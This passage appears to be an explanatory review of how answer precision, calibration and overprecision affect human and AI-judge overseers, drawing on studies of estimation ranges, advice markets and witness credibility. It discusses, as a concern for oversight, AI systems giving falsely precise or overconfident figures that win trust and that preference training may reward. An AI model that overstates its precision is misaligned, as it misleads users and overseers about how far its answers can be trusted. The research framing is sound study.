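# How the precision of an AI system's answers affects overseers' trust and their ability to find errors

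## What precision means in an answer, and what an overseer can see of it

The precision of an answer is how finely it picks out one possibility among many. "In 1879" is more precise than "in the nineteenth century", and "3,172" is more precise than "about three thousand". Accuracy is how close an answer comes to the truth, and an answer at any level of precision can be right or wrong. Psychologists and forecasters have studied the relation between precision and accuracy for decades, mostly with people giving the answers. It now matters for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because a model can produce an exact-looking figure whether or not anything supports it. A model that is unsure can instead give a range or decline to answer. Overseers' preferences partly determine which of these responses developers end up encouraging. An overseer is anyone or anything that judges an AI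 system's output: a user, a paid rater, an expert reviewer, or another AI model.

### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks an AI system how many of the 15,860 households in a town own an electric car. The only evidence is a random survey of 400 households, 80 of which own one. The system could give any of these answers:

- 3,172.
- About 3,200.
- About 3,200, and with 90% confidence between 2,650 and 3,700.
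- With 90% confidence between 2,650 and 3,700.

All four come from the same survey. The exact figure, 3,172, is 20% of 15,860, and the arithmetic is correct. But a random sample of 400 gives this estimate a standard error of two percentage points, so the 90% range extends about 520 households on either side. The last three digits of 3,172 therefore give almost no information about the town. An answer that is more exact than its evidence allows has false precision. It can have too many digits, as here, or too narrow a range, such as "between 3,150 and 3,190, with 90% confidence".

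People use "precision" for at least four features of an answer, and experiments on the subject do not all vary the same one.

The most obvious sign of precision is the number of digits. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, explains that listeners take round numbers as approximations and other numbers as exact. Calling 52 "50" is therefore usually fine, while calling 50 "52" can mislead. By the same convention, readers would take "3,172" as an exact count. "About 3,200" avoids that impression, but it doesn't show whether the speaker knows the exact value and rounded it for simplicity or doesn't know it.

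Width is the distance between the bounds of a range, and a narrower range is more precise. But width means little without a confidence level. Teigen (2022) points out in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* that these are two separate measures of uncertainty, and that a speaker can trade one for the other. The car survey supports both "between 2,650 and 3,700, with 90% confidence" and "between 2,900 and 3,450, with 60% confidence". The second range is about half as wide and equally honest. Width also doesn't depend on how exactly the bounds are stated. "Between 2,651 and 3,693" is a wide range with very exact bounds, and it looks odd because speakers normally give round ones. In Teigen's example, weather forecasters predict 10–30 mm of rain, never 9–31.

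Answers also differ in whether they include a range around a best guess. "About 3,200, and with 90% confidence between 2,650 and 3,700" adds a range to "about 3,200" but still gives the reader a single number to write into a budget, which a range alone would not. Comparing a point estimate (an answer in the form of a single number) with the same estimate plus a range tests the effect of format, while comparing a narrow range with a wide one tests the effect of width. People could dislike wide ranges and still welcome a range added to a best guess.

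Claims in words also vary in precision, which is usually called specificity or granularity. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) uses two scales of granularity, one running from days through years to centuries and the other from cities to continents. In its example, a model produces several different birth dates for Einstein, all in 1879, so the sensible answer is "1879". "Probably March 10, 1879" is worse because the hedge lowers the confidence without making the claim less specific, so the reader cannot tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

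*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "overcommitment" for false precision in words, meaning a claim at a level of detail that the evidence does not support. In the paper's example, the evidence shows that the parties signed an agreement in Geneva, and a model's draft adds a year that appears nowhere in that evidence. A claim can be overcommitted even if it is true. The year might happen to be right, just as the town might happen to have exactly 3,172 electric-car households, but the answer would still be more exact than the evidence justified.

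### Informativeness, coverage and calibration

Informativeness is how far an answer narrows down the possibilities, whether or not it is right. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) gives the example of a forecaster choosing between three forecasts of next year's inflation: 5%, 4–6% and 2–20%. The 2–20% range is the most likely to contain the true rate, but it is too wide to be much use.

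Ellinger and Groh put a number on this for dates. They start from a window of 1,000 years, treat an answer that wide as worthless, and measure how much of the uncertainty a finer answer removes:

informativeness = log(window ÷ span of the answer) ÷ log(window ÷ one day)

Naming the century scores 0.18 on this formula, the decade 0.36, the year 0.54 and the exact day 1. But if the reader already knows the century, the window is 100 years and naming the year scores only 0.44.

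To turn informativeness into a grade for answers, Ellinger and Groh give a correct answer its score, a missing answer zero, and a wrong answer minus one. Some simple algebra shows what this encourages. A model that is certain of the year gets 0.54 by stopping there. Adding the day gains it more on average only if the chance of having the day right is above 77%. If wrong answers cost nothing, as in some earlier evaluations, the threshold drops to 54%. Whether an exact guess pays thus depends heavily on the price of a miss. (For numerical ranges, a rule called the interval score sets a price of this kind on both width and misses.)

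The remaining terms concern whether stated confidence is accurate. Suppose a model answers the electric-car question for ten different towns, giving a 90% range for each. Vehicle registrations later show that six of the ten ranges contain the true number.

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the truth, here 60%. A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so 90% ranges from a calibrated source would have a coverage of about 90% over a long run. This model falls well short because its ranges are too narrow for the confidence it attaches to them, which psychologists call overprecision. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separate overprecision from two other things also called overconfidence. These are overestimation, as when a student thinks he got five quiz questions right but got three, and overplacement, as when a student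 thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is too much certainty about where the answer lies, and a person can have it while thinking poorly of their own performance.

Coverage is a property of a set of answers. A perfectly calibrated source of 90% ranges misses one time in ten, so nobody can call any one of the four ranges that missed miscalibrated from its outcome alone. A single hit proves just as little. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) makes the same point about probabilities. If a person gives a statement a .7 chance of being true and it turns out false, the judgment may still have been sound. But if the person gives .7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong.

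If a calibrated source gave ten independent ranges, eight or fewer would contain the true answer about a quarter of the time, so a score of eight would be weak evidence of overprecision. A score of six or fewer would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the invented model is probably overprecise. Finding this out required ten questions and their true answers, and the case would be much less clear with five.

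Good coverage doesn't show that each range is useful either. A source could give nine ranges so wide that they were certain to contain the answer and one very narrow range that missed it, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this kind of calibration is a property of the aggregate and does not establish that individual forecasts are sound. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives a more realistic example, a forecaster who ignores the current weather and issues the same long-run spread of possibilities every day. Over time the ranges have the right coverage, but they don't help anyone making a decision about tomorrow. The paper's standard is therefore that a forecast should be as narrow as possible, provided that it is calibrated. A bare point estimate is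 the opposite extreme. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) describes a forecast that puts all its probability on one value as perfectly narrow but probably poorly calibrated.

### What an overseer can see, and when

Gneiting and colleagues also note that the narrowness of a forecast is a property of the forecast alone, while calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events. An overseer can therefore see how precise an answer is as soon as it arrives, but cannot see how accurate it is until the truth is known. Calibration takes longer still to assess, because it requires many answers whose outcomes are known. Yaniv and Foster noted that this difference in timing gives human advisers an incentive to be exact, since they are rewarded for being informative immediately and for being accurate only later.

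Some overseers learn the truth, though how soon varies. A person who follows a rain forecast finds out the next day, and a researcher running a benchmark (a fixed test with known answers) has the truth from the start. Over enough questions, they can work out coverage and stop listening to a source that misses too often.

Many overseers never learn the correct answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual case once a model is in use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. That person may be asking because they don't know the answer, and may never check it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) considers the harder case in which the overseer could not reproduce the model's reasoning or computation even if they wanted to. For these overseers, Yaniv and Foster's delay in learning the truth becomes permanent, so an exact answer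 can gain trust by looking informative and never lose it by being wrong.

An overseer who knows that 3,172 came from a survey of 400 households can still spot the false precision immediately, without registration records, by asking what a sample of that size can support. But the overseer needs to see the evidence, and with a chatbot that often isn't possible. Ulmer and colleagues observe that users of language models can assess only the response, not the reasoning process and intent behind it, which people would probe in a human adviser.

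An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade the output of another model, or its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common arrangements: the judge scores one answer on a scale, picks the better of two, or grades an answer against a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the third as the standard protocol for grading factual questions, in which the judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict. A judge with a reference is in the position of an overseer who knows the truth, while a judge without one has only the answer and what it learned in training, which puts it closer to the ordinary user. AI judges still need to be considered separately from people, because they can grade far more answers than human raters can and developers can feed the grades back into training. Findings about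 how people react to exact numbers also may not apply to language models.

### Trust, reliance and catching errors

Studies in this area also differ in what they measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people making decisions with AI advice, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Experimenters measure trust by asking people about it, for instance with a rating scale, and reliance by watching what people do. In the electric-car case, a person who first guesses 2,000, then reads "about 3,200" and settles on 2,600 has moved halfway to the advice, whatever trust rating they give. Trust and reliance don't always match. A user may have little trust in a chatbot and copy its number anyway because they have no other number to use.

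Neither one shows whether the person can tell good answers from bad. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the distinction. This is why most of the experiments they review record a person's decision both before and after the advice. Wrong advice does harm if someone who was right beforehand switches to it, but not if they keep their original answer. A plain count of how often people end up agreeing with the AI combines those who switched with those who had the same answer as the AI all along.

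A measure of error detection also has to count the correct answers that a reviewer wrongly rejects. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and a reviewer rejects half of the 100 at random, the reviewer will catch about 10 errors but also reject about 40 correct answers. Similarly, a form of answer that made people warier of every answer would lower trust and reliance and lead them to catch more errors, without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

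Reviewers of numerical answers must also decide what counts as an error. It could be an answer that misses the truth, or one that is more exact than its evidence allows. If the evidence supports only a rough estimate, "3,172" is an error in the second sense even if the true count is 3,180.

The evidence on precision and oversight bears on two questions. The first is whether overseers reward false precision, by trusting an answer more or following it further when it is more exact than the evidence supports. The second is which forms of answer help overseers notice false precision, such as a figure of "3,172" when the survey supports only something between 2,650 and 3,700. Even if overseers do reward false precision, the second question remains open, because they might pick the exact figure whenever they have to choose between two answers but still catch the problem when the evidence appears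 next to the number.

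## The United Nations question: readers prefer a narrow miss to a wide hit

In 1987 the United Nations had 159 member countries. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster gave people that figure along with two estimates of it, 140–150 and 50–300, and asked which estimate was better. Ninety percent chose 140–150, even though they knew that only the other range contained the true number.

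The UN question comes from the third of three studies in Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995). In all three, participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities in order of preference. Yaniv and Foster had used a similar task in an earlier paper, *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), which asked people to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides and later compares them with the truth. In one item, aide A estimated federal spending on education in 1987 at $20–40 billion, aide B estimated it at $18–20 billion, and the actual figure was $22.5 billion. Respondents then indicated which aide they would rather consult in future.

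### Charging an estimate for its error and its width

Yaniv and Foster explain these preferences as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Their measure of accuracy depends on how precise the speaker claimed to be. If John promises to arrive at 5:00 and Bill promises to arrive "fivish", and both arrive at 5:15, John seems later. Yaniv and Foster therefore divide the distance between the truth and the middle of the range by the width of the range, and call the result the normalized error. A range contains the truth if and only if its normalized error is 0.5 or less.

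Their model adds a second charge, which grows with width. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, credit the 1995 paper with the natural logarithm of width as an approximation to how people judge differences in informativeness. With that choice the model becomes:

loss = |truth − midpoint| ÷ width + k × ln(width)

A lower loss means a better estimate, and k is the weight a reader puts on informativeness. Because of the logarithm, only the ratio of two widths matters. Increasing the width from 10 to 20 raises the logarithmic term as much as increasing it from 100 to 200, and it makes no difference whether the widths are in feet or metres.

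For the UN question, the range 140–150 has its midpoint at 145, 14 away from the truth. Dividing by the width of 10 gives a normalized error of 1.4. The range 50–300 has its midpoint at 175, 16 away, and dividing by 250 gives about 0.06. The narrow answer is worse on accuracy by about 1.34 but better on width by k × ln(25), or about 3.22k, so it scores better for any reader whose k is above about 0.42.

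The same calculation for other pairs of estimates in Yaniv and Foster's papers shows how much the threshold varies:

| True value | Wider range (normalized error) | Narrower range (normalized error) | Narrower range wins if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 UN members | 50–300 (0.06) | 140–150 (1.4) | 0.42 |
| $22.5 billion on education | 20–40 (0.38) | 18–20 (1.75) | 0.60 |
| A person aged 39 | 25–40 (0.43) | 40–42 (1.0) | 0.28 |
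| 159 UN members | 120–140 (1.45) | 130–132 (14) | 5.5 |

In the last row both ranges miss by nearly the same distance, but 130–132 claims ten times the precision, and only a reader with an extreme taste for narrow answers would prefer it. The size of the miss matters just as much. If the UN had had 250 members, 50–300 would still have been right, and the threshold for preferring 140–150 would have risen from 0.42 to about 3.2. The 90% result is therefore about a near miss. (The interval score would also favor 140–150 if both answers were 90% ranges, but not if they were 95% ranges.)

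The model also predicts that some readers will penalize false precision once they know the truth. Suppose the town with the electric-car survey turns out to have 3,200 such households. If we treat the exact figure of 3,172 as a range one household wide, its normalized error is 28, and any reader with a k below about 4 would prefer "between 2,650 and 3,700".

In each of the first three rows, the narrower range also has the midpoint closer to the truth: 14 away against 16 for the UN, $3.5 billion against $7.5 billion for education, and two years against six and a half for the person's age. Someone who ignored width and compared only the best guesses would have made the same choices, so we can't tell from the UN question alone whether people were rewarding narrowness. Better evidence is that the rankings across the three 1995 studies fitted a model with separate terms for accuracy and informativeness.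 A single question would be a better test if it paired a narrow miss with a wide hit whose midpoint was closer to the truth.

A forecaster may know the average error to expect without knowing how far off a particular best guess will be. If the model is right, the range width with the lowest expected loss is that average error divided by k. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, a reader with a k of 0.42 will on average prefer ranges that contain the truth about 66% of the time, and a reader with a k of 1 will prefer ranges that contain it 31% of the time. Ranges with 90% coverage are ideal only for a reader whose k is about 0.24, and that reader would have chosen 50–300. So, under these assumptions, everyone who picks 140–150 would on average rate an overprecise source higher than an equally knowledgeable source of calibrated 90% ranges, even after checking every answer against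 the truth.

### How people set the width of their own estimates

People often give ranges that are too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer. If the students had been well calibrated, 2% of the ranges would have missed, but 42% did. Warning people about the problem did not get them to widen their ranges enough. Business managers who gave 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries did no better than laypeople usually do. Between 38% and 58% of their ranges contained the true value, depending on the sample.

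In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster looked for an explanation by putting 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, to three groups of 43 or 44 students at the University of Chicago. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and chose one of several scales for each answer, such as centuries, decades or single years. The second group gave 95% confidence ranges. The third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

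The 95% ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, compared with 45% for the plus-or-minus group and 55% for the casual group. The casual group's figure falls to 46% without answers on the coarsest scale, which covered every possibility and couldn't miss. Asking for 95% confidence thus made very little difference, and that group's ranges were not significantly wider than those of the students imagining a chat with a friend.

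To measure how far the second group fell short, Yaniv and Foster calculated the factor by which each student would have had to widen every range, keeping its midpoint, to reach 95% coverage. The lowest factor was 5 and the median was 17. If a student put the population of the United States at 200–260 million, widening that range by a factor of 5 would give 80–380 million, and widening it by 17 would give a range from below zero to 740 million. In classroom demonstrations, students often objected that estimates like these would be worthless.

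Even so, the widths were informative, because students in the 95% group were usually further off when they gave a wider range. For each student, Yaniv and Foster correlated the logarithm of the range's width with the logarithm of the distance between its midpoint and the truth. The correlation averaged 0.76 in this group.

Width can predict error well even when coverage is terrible. Suppose a source gives ranges that are 10, 100 and 1,000 wide, and its midpoints are off by 8, 80 and 800. All three ranges miss, so coverage is zero, but width predicts error perfectly. Anyone who knew the source's record could double its ranges and include the true value every time. Shrinking every range by the same factor lowers coverage but doesn't change the correlation between the logarithms of width and error. The students' ranges were also too narrow, but their errors varied a lot relative to width. Their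 midpoints were typically off by about one full width, so doubling the ranges would have brought coverage to only about half. The factor of 17 reflects a minority of enormous misses, with about one answer in twenty off by more than ten times its width.

Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an intuitive range as a prediction of the size of the error, rather than as bounds that very probably contain the truth. For example, someone who dates an event to a decade is likely to be off by up to two decades, and very unlikely to be off by a century.

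Some of the 0.76 probably comes from the questions, though. Quantities with large values, such as populations, tend to produce both wide ranges and large errors, whoever is answering. The casual group's results avoid this problem because each question had its own set of scales. If those students had answered every question on the finest scale, they would have been right 5% of the time, and on the second-coarsest scale 67%. They were actually right between 37% and 56% of the time on these scales, with no steady rise from fine to coarse, because they chose coarser scales when they knew less.

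Width is a poorer guide when the ranges come from different people. *Self-selected interval judgments compared to point judgments* describes an experiment in which 31 people estimated the weights of boxes and chose their own ranges. Only 20.8% of the ranges contained the true weight, and individual hit rates ran from 0% to 75.6%. People whose ranges were wider on average were right far more often (a correlation of 0.82). If they had widened their ranges only enough to make up for knowing less, they would have been right about as often as everyone else, so much of the difference in width was apparently habit. An overseer comparing two unfamiliar sources therefore can't tell whether the one with narrower ranges knows more or just tends to give narrow ranges.

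### Answering more precisely than one's own confidence allows

People might give overprecise ranges because they wrongly think the ranges are wide enough, or because they know an honest range would be very wide and don't want to give it. Experiments at the University of Haifa found both.

In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) had 40 students answer 40 questions twice, once with a narrow range or exact value and once with a range about five times as wide on average. The students then imagined being an expert witness before a government committee and, for each question, chose which answer to submit. They submitted the narrow one 41% of the time. Of their submitted answers, 59% were correct, compared with 32% if they had always submitted the narrow answer and 75% if they had always submitted the wide one. They chose with some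 skill, since the narrow answers they submitted were right half the time and the ones they didn't submit only 21% of the time.

In a second experiment, students also rated their confidence in their answers. On average, they gave their narrow answers a 45% chance of being right, and 28% were. For the wide answers, the figures were much closer, at 71% and 65%. Even when students were completely certain of a narrow answer, it was right only 69% of the time. Still, given one correct and one incorrect answer from the same student, a reader who chose the one with the higher confidence rating would have been right about three times in four.

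Goldsmith and colleagues proposed that people give the most precise answer that clears some minimum level of confidence. Ackerman and Goldsmith objected that a person who has no idea when Disney released *Snow White* would then have to say something like "between 1880 and 1970" to feel reasonably sure, and people don't talk that way. They proposed that an answer must also clear a minimum level of informativeness. They predicted that people who know too little to meet both requirements would often give an informative answer without being confident enough in it.

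To test this, Ackerman and Goldsmith gave 24 students moderately hard and very hard questions, let them answer with ranges of any width, and told them to be as helpful as possible to a friend. The students could have made their very hard answers as safe as the others by widening them, but their confidence averaged only 60% on the very hard questions, compared with 71% on the moderately hard ones. The researchers then estimated each student's minimum confidence level from the point at which that student's confidence ratings suddenly became common. These minimums averaged 69%. On the very hard questions, 45% of answers fell below the student's own minimum, compared with 27% on the moderately hard ones.

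Two further experiments make other explanations less likely. In one, students gave equally precise answers when nobody asked for confidence ratings, so they weren't using a low rating as a disclaimer. In the other, students first read short texts containing the answers to half of a set of very hard questions. This reduced violations on the same questions, with 25% of answers falling below students' minimum when they had read the relevant text and 45% when they hadn't.

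In the last experiment, a new group of 24 students could also respond "don't know". They chose it for 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the moderate ones, mostly where their confidence was low. Answers below the students' own minimum fell from about 35% in the first experiment to 17%. A second method of estimating the minimum gave higher numbers but a similar drop, from 52% to 32%. Ackerman and Goldsmith suspect that some of these answers remained because people feel uncomfortable saying "don't know" too often.

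The option did much less for accuracy. Of the answers students chose to give to the very hard questions, 39% were correct, compared with 37% when they had to answer everything, while their average confidence rose from 60% to 69%. Students used "don't know" to skip many answers they doubted, but they still gave the wrong answers they were confident in. Someone who received only the remaining answers would have needed to discount the students' confidence more, even though the answers were slightly more accurate.

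### Whether such guesses are reasonable

In *Good Guesses*, the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue that it is often rational to give up some accuracy to be more informative. In their example, Latif has to choose among four law schools, and past students in his position went to Yale 38% of the time, Harvard 30%, Stanford 20% and NYU 12%. "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go, though it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is fine too. "Not Yale" is a strange guess, even though at 62% it is much more likely to be true than "Yale". On their account, a guesser balances the chance of being right against how specific the guess is, and reasonable people can strike that balance differently. If being right were all that mattered, the best guess would be "one of those four". *Guessing as Compression*, which defends a different theory of guessing, gives the similar example that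 "some country will win the World Cup" is almost certainly true but useless as a guess.

The same argument applies to ranges. Someone who says the UN has "140 to 150" members, while privately giving that range a 45% chance of being right, is doing much the same thing as someone who guesses "Yale". This is ordinary in casual conversation, where the friend who asked would not find "50 to 300" helpful.

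Dorst and Mandelkern's account does not justify the respondents who preferred 140–150 after learning the truth. Under one of its rules, a guess that includes one possibility must also include every more probable one, so for a reader who knows the answer is 159, any acceptable guess must include 159. A different defense of those respondents is that they were judging the source. The senator choosing an aide for next time might reasonably think that the one who said $18–20 billion knows more about the budget, although a single answer is weak evidence for that.

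Narrow ranges are harder to defend when the request names a confidence level, because asking for a 95% range settles how accurate the speaker should aim to be and leaves only the question of which range achieves it. The evidence supports the explanation that the Chicago students ignored the unfamiliar wording and gave an everyday guess. Their 95% ranges were about as wide as the casual ones, and Teigen describes software developers whose estimates of working time were equally wide whether the instructions asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. But even if the habit is natural, a budget officer who reads "95%" is misinformed if such ranges contain the true figure only 43% of the time.

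The defense also takes people's beliefs as given, but people were too confident in those beliefs. In Ackerman and Goldsmith's first experiment, students rated their answers to the very hard questions as 60% likely to be right, and 37% were. A confidence rating of 60% is no more informative than one of 40%, so the wish to be informative doesn't obviously explain the 23-point gap. Some of the overprecision comes from reluctance to give wide ranges, and some of the rest comes from mistaken confidence.

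### From trivia to AI answers

The largest obstacle to applying the UN result to AI oversight is that respondents knew the correct number before they judged the estimates, while a user who asks a chatbot for a figure usually doesn't. It is hard to say how this difference would change the result. Users who don't know the answer can't see that 140–150 is wrong, which should make that range more attractive. They also can't see that it is only slightly wrong, so a cautious user might prefer the wide range.

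The tasks were also unlike most reviewing. General-knowledge questions come with no evidence to inspect, whereas the electric-car estimate rested on a survey. Most of the people giving estimates were students. The managers' poor coverage suggests that expertise in a field does not eliminate overprecision. *Measure-Observe-Remeasure* (2024) suggests the same. It had 14 people analyze data containing deliberate noise, and nearly 70% of their ranges contained the true value, with most participants below 95%. These findings do not establish how expert reviewers would rate other people's ranges, or whether the width of a language model's ranges tracks its errors as the students' did. The UN question also compared two ranges without best guesses. Gaertig and Simmons later tested what happens when a forecaster adds a range to a best guess.

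Teigen reports an early study in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it, even though the wider range is at least as likely to be true. A parallel group, asked which statement they would be more skeptical about, also picked the precise one. Overseers could therefore favor an exact figure when asked to choose the better answer but question the same figure when asked to look for errors.

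## The market for advice: precise advisers win buyers

People who buy advice have to choose an adviser before they know the right answer, so they resemble a chatbot's users more than the people who answered the UN question do. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which some participants tried to sell advice to others. The advisers were overconfident, which helped them sell their advice, and competition made them more overconfident.

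### Buying advice without seeing it

At a 2009 conference, Moore described what appears to be the same experiment. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers.

Each adviser divided 100 percentage points among ten-pound weight ranges instead of giving a single number (Ariely, 2009, *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*). One adviser might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each of the ranges next to it, while a more confident one might put all 100% on 170–179. Before choosing, buyers saw each adviser's percentages but not the weight ranges that went with them, so they could tell how confident an adviser was but not whether the adviser thought the person was light or heavy.

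Buyers therefore couldn't reject an answer for looking wrong for the photograph. They had only the precision of the advice and their memory of earlier rounds to go on. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reprints a *New Scientist* report. Over the eight rounds, the advisers' answers became increasingly precise but, as Ariely notes, no more accurate. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

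In another version, each buyer had a single adviser and decided only whether to buy. Overconfidence still helped these advisers sell, but their answers no longer became more precise from round to round, apparently because buyers couldn't compare advisers. In a third study, Radzevick and Moore found that competition drove overconfidence even when advisers varied in quality. This is more worrying because exaggeration can hide which of them knows the most, whereas a buyer loses nothing by picking the most confident adviser when all of them know equally little.

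### How confidence rises without knowledge

Psychologists call the assumption that a more confident source is a better one the "confidence heuristic". The assumption is often right. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) found that when two people had to agree on an answer, the one with stronger evidence typically suggested an answer first, which may help persuade the other. But an adviser can raise a 70 to a 100 without learning anything new about the photograph. If buyers prefer the 100, advisers have a reason to keep raising their numbers. Training AI models on people's preferences between answers is a similar selection process.

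Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe a "confidence arms race" of this kind among politicians. If every candidate ends up expressing maximal confidence, voters can't use confidence to tell them apart.

Suppose a buyer is choosing among four advisers who have a 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% chance of naming the right weight range. If they all state these chances honestly, a buyer who picks the most confident adviser will get the right range 70% of the time. If all four claim 100%, the buyer can only pick at random and will get it 55% of the time. The buyer does worst when only the weakest adviser exaggerates and so appears the most confident, because that adviser is right 40% of the time. But if all four add 20 points to their honest figure, the best adviser still looks best, and the buyer chooses correctly but expects to be right 90% of the time instead of 70%. Buyers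 choose badly when some advisers exaggerate more than others, or when all of them claim the maximum.

Advisers may knowingly exaggerate their confidence because they expect to gain by it or think that admitting uncertainty would hurt them (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023, citing Van Zant, 2022, among others). Other advisers sincerely believe what they say. Moore and Bazerman report an argument that sincere overconfidence is more convincing than faked overconfidence, since people who know they are faking may waver. Looking only for dishonest advisers would therefore miss many of the overconfident ones.

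Even people who know that someone's confidence is arbitrary sometimes favor that person. In an experiment that Moore and Bazerman describe, researchers told some people, chosen at random, that they had done very well on a math test and told others that they had done poorly. The two groups then did about equally well on a second test. Observers who knew that the researchers had assigned confidence at random still bet money on the confident group. They may have believed that confidence itself improves performance. That is a different mistake from taking confidence as a sign of knowledge, but both lead people to choose the more confident person.

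### Exact digits as a sign of confidence

Outside the laboratory, people often give a number without saying how sure they are, so listeners have to guess. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether listeners base that guess on the number of digits. In their first experiment, summarized in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions and rated how confident each person had been. The ratings were higher when the answers had more digits, such as 20.85 miles rather than 21.

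The second experiment was a pricing game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which players heard price suggestions from an audience. Some suggestions were round, such as $60, and others were more precise, such as $63. Players then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that they preferred those who had given the more precise estimates. A listener who takes "$60" as rounded to the nearest ten dollars and "$63" as rounded to the nearest dollar would consider the second suggestion ten times as precise as the first.

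This preference would make sense if people who give exact numbers usually know more. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) tested this with 40 people in Adelaide in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*. Participants read 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number that did not end in zero, and then answered questions about 20 of them. Just over half of their answers still ended in at least one zero. Chance would give about one in ten, so people were evidently rounding when they weren't sure.

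For each participant, Welsh and colleagues calculated the correlation between the precision of an answer, measured by how few zeros it ended in, and its accuracy. The average correlation was weak, at 0.22, and 29 of the 40 were positive. Participants' own confidence ratings correlated with accuracy only slightly more strongly, at 0.27 on average. Among participants who varied their precision, the average correlation between precision and accuracy was still 0.18 after the researchers controlled for stated confidence, so precision gave some information that the ratings did not. The researchers expected the link to be stronger in ordinary use, because this study had no round true answers, which weakened the link. In a pilot study where people found the questions very hard, the correlation was 0.51.

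So exact digits are a reasonable clue when one person gives several answers, but they can mislead when the choice is between people, as it was in the pricing game. Seven of the Adelaide participants never rounded. Their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues concluded that these people simply typed in something when they didn't know the last digits. The group was small, but the difference was large. A randomly chosen member had about a 95% chance of being less accurate than a randomly chosen participant from outside the group. Someone who hired an adviser for exact digits could easily have picked one of them. As with the widths of ranges, differences in precision between people may reflect habit more than knowledge.

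Rounding also matters in the bounds of a range. In an earlier study, 123 petroleum professionals had given ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value, but only 42% of the ranges contained it. More than 95% of the ranges had rounded bounds. Welsh and colleagues extended each end by half of its last specified unit, so that "100 to 500" became "50 to 550", and the share containing the true value rose to 51%. Some apparent overprecision may therefore come from reading a speaker's round numbers as exact, though most of the gap between 42% and 80% remained.

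### Witnesses whose mistakes come out

Being exact or confident could still be a bad strategy if people later punish errors. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, tested this with courtroom testimony. In one experiment, as the British Psychological Society describes it, participants compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. After that, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

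The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but participants used a claim they could check to judge how far to trust a witness on one they couldn't. An overseer could do the same with an AI system by checking a few of its figures, if its confidence in those figures is a fair guide to its confidence elsewhere.

In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had participants choose between two opposing witnesses to an accident. Their choices depended on whether a witness had been confident when right and doubtful when wrong, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained them. The researchers proposed that people presume a source is well calibrated until they get evidence about its calibration. This would explain why confidence is persuasive at first and why a confident error damages a source's credibility so much.

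Comparing confidence with accuracy is harder than noticing either one. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used both confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only adults judged people less credible when they were poorly calibrated.

### When checking is free, costly or impossible

Participants in the witness experiments received the evidence without having to look for it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied how easy the evidence was to get. Participants again estimated people's weights from photographs, but the researchers invented the advisers so that they could set confidence and accuracy independently. After making each estimate, participants saw an adviser's confidence in one ten-pound range and could then revise their estimate. Confident advisers averaged 95% confidence and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisers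 named the right range for five photographs in a row, and inaccurate ones missed by two to four ranges every time.

These advisers gave ranges of the same width but with different confidence, which amounts to a difference in precision. If an adviser's uncertainty follows a bell curve centered on the range, 95% confidence in a ten-pound range is equivalent to a 90% range about 8 pounds wide, and 30% confidence is equivalent to one about 43 pounds wide.

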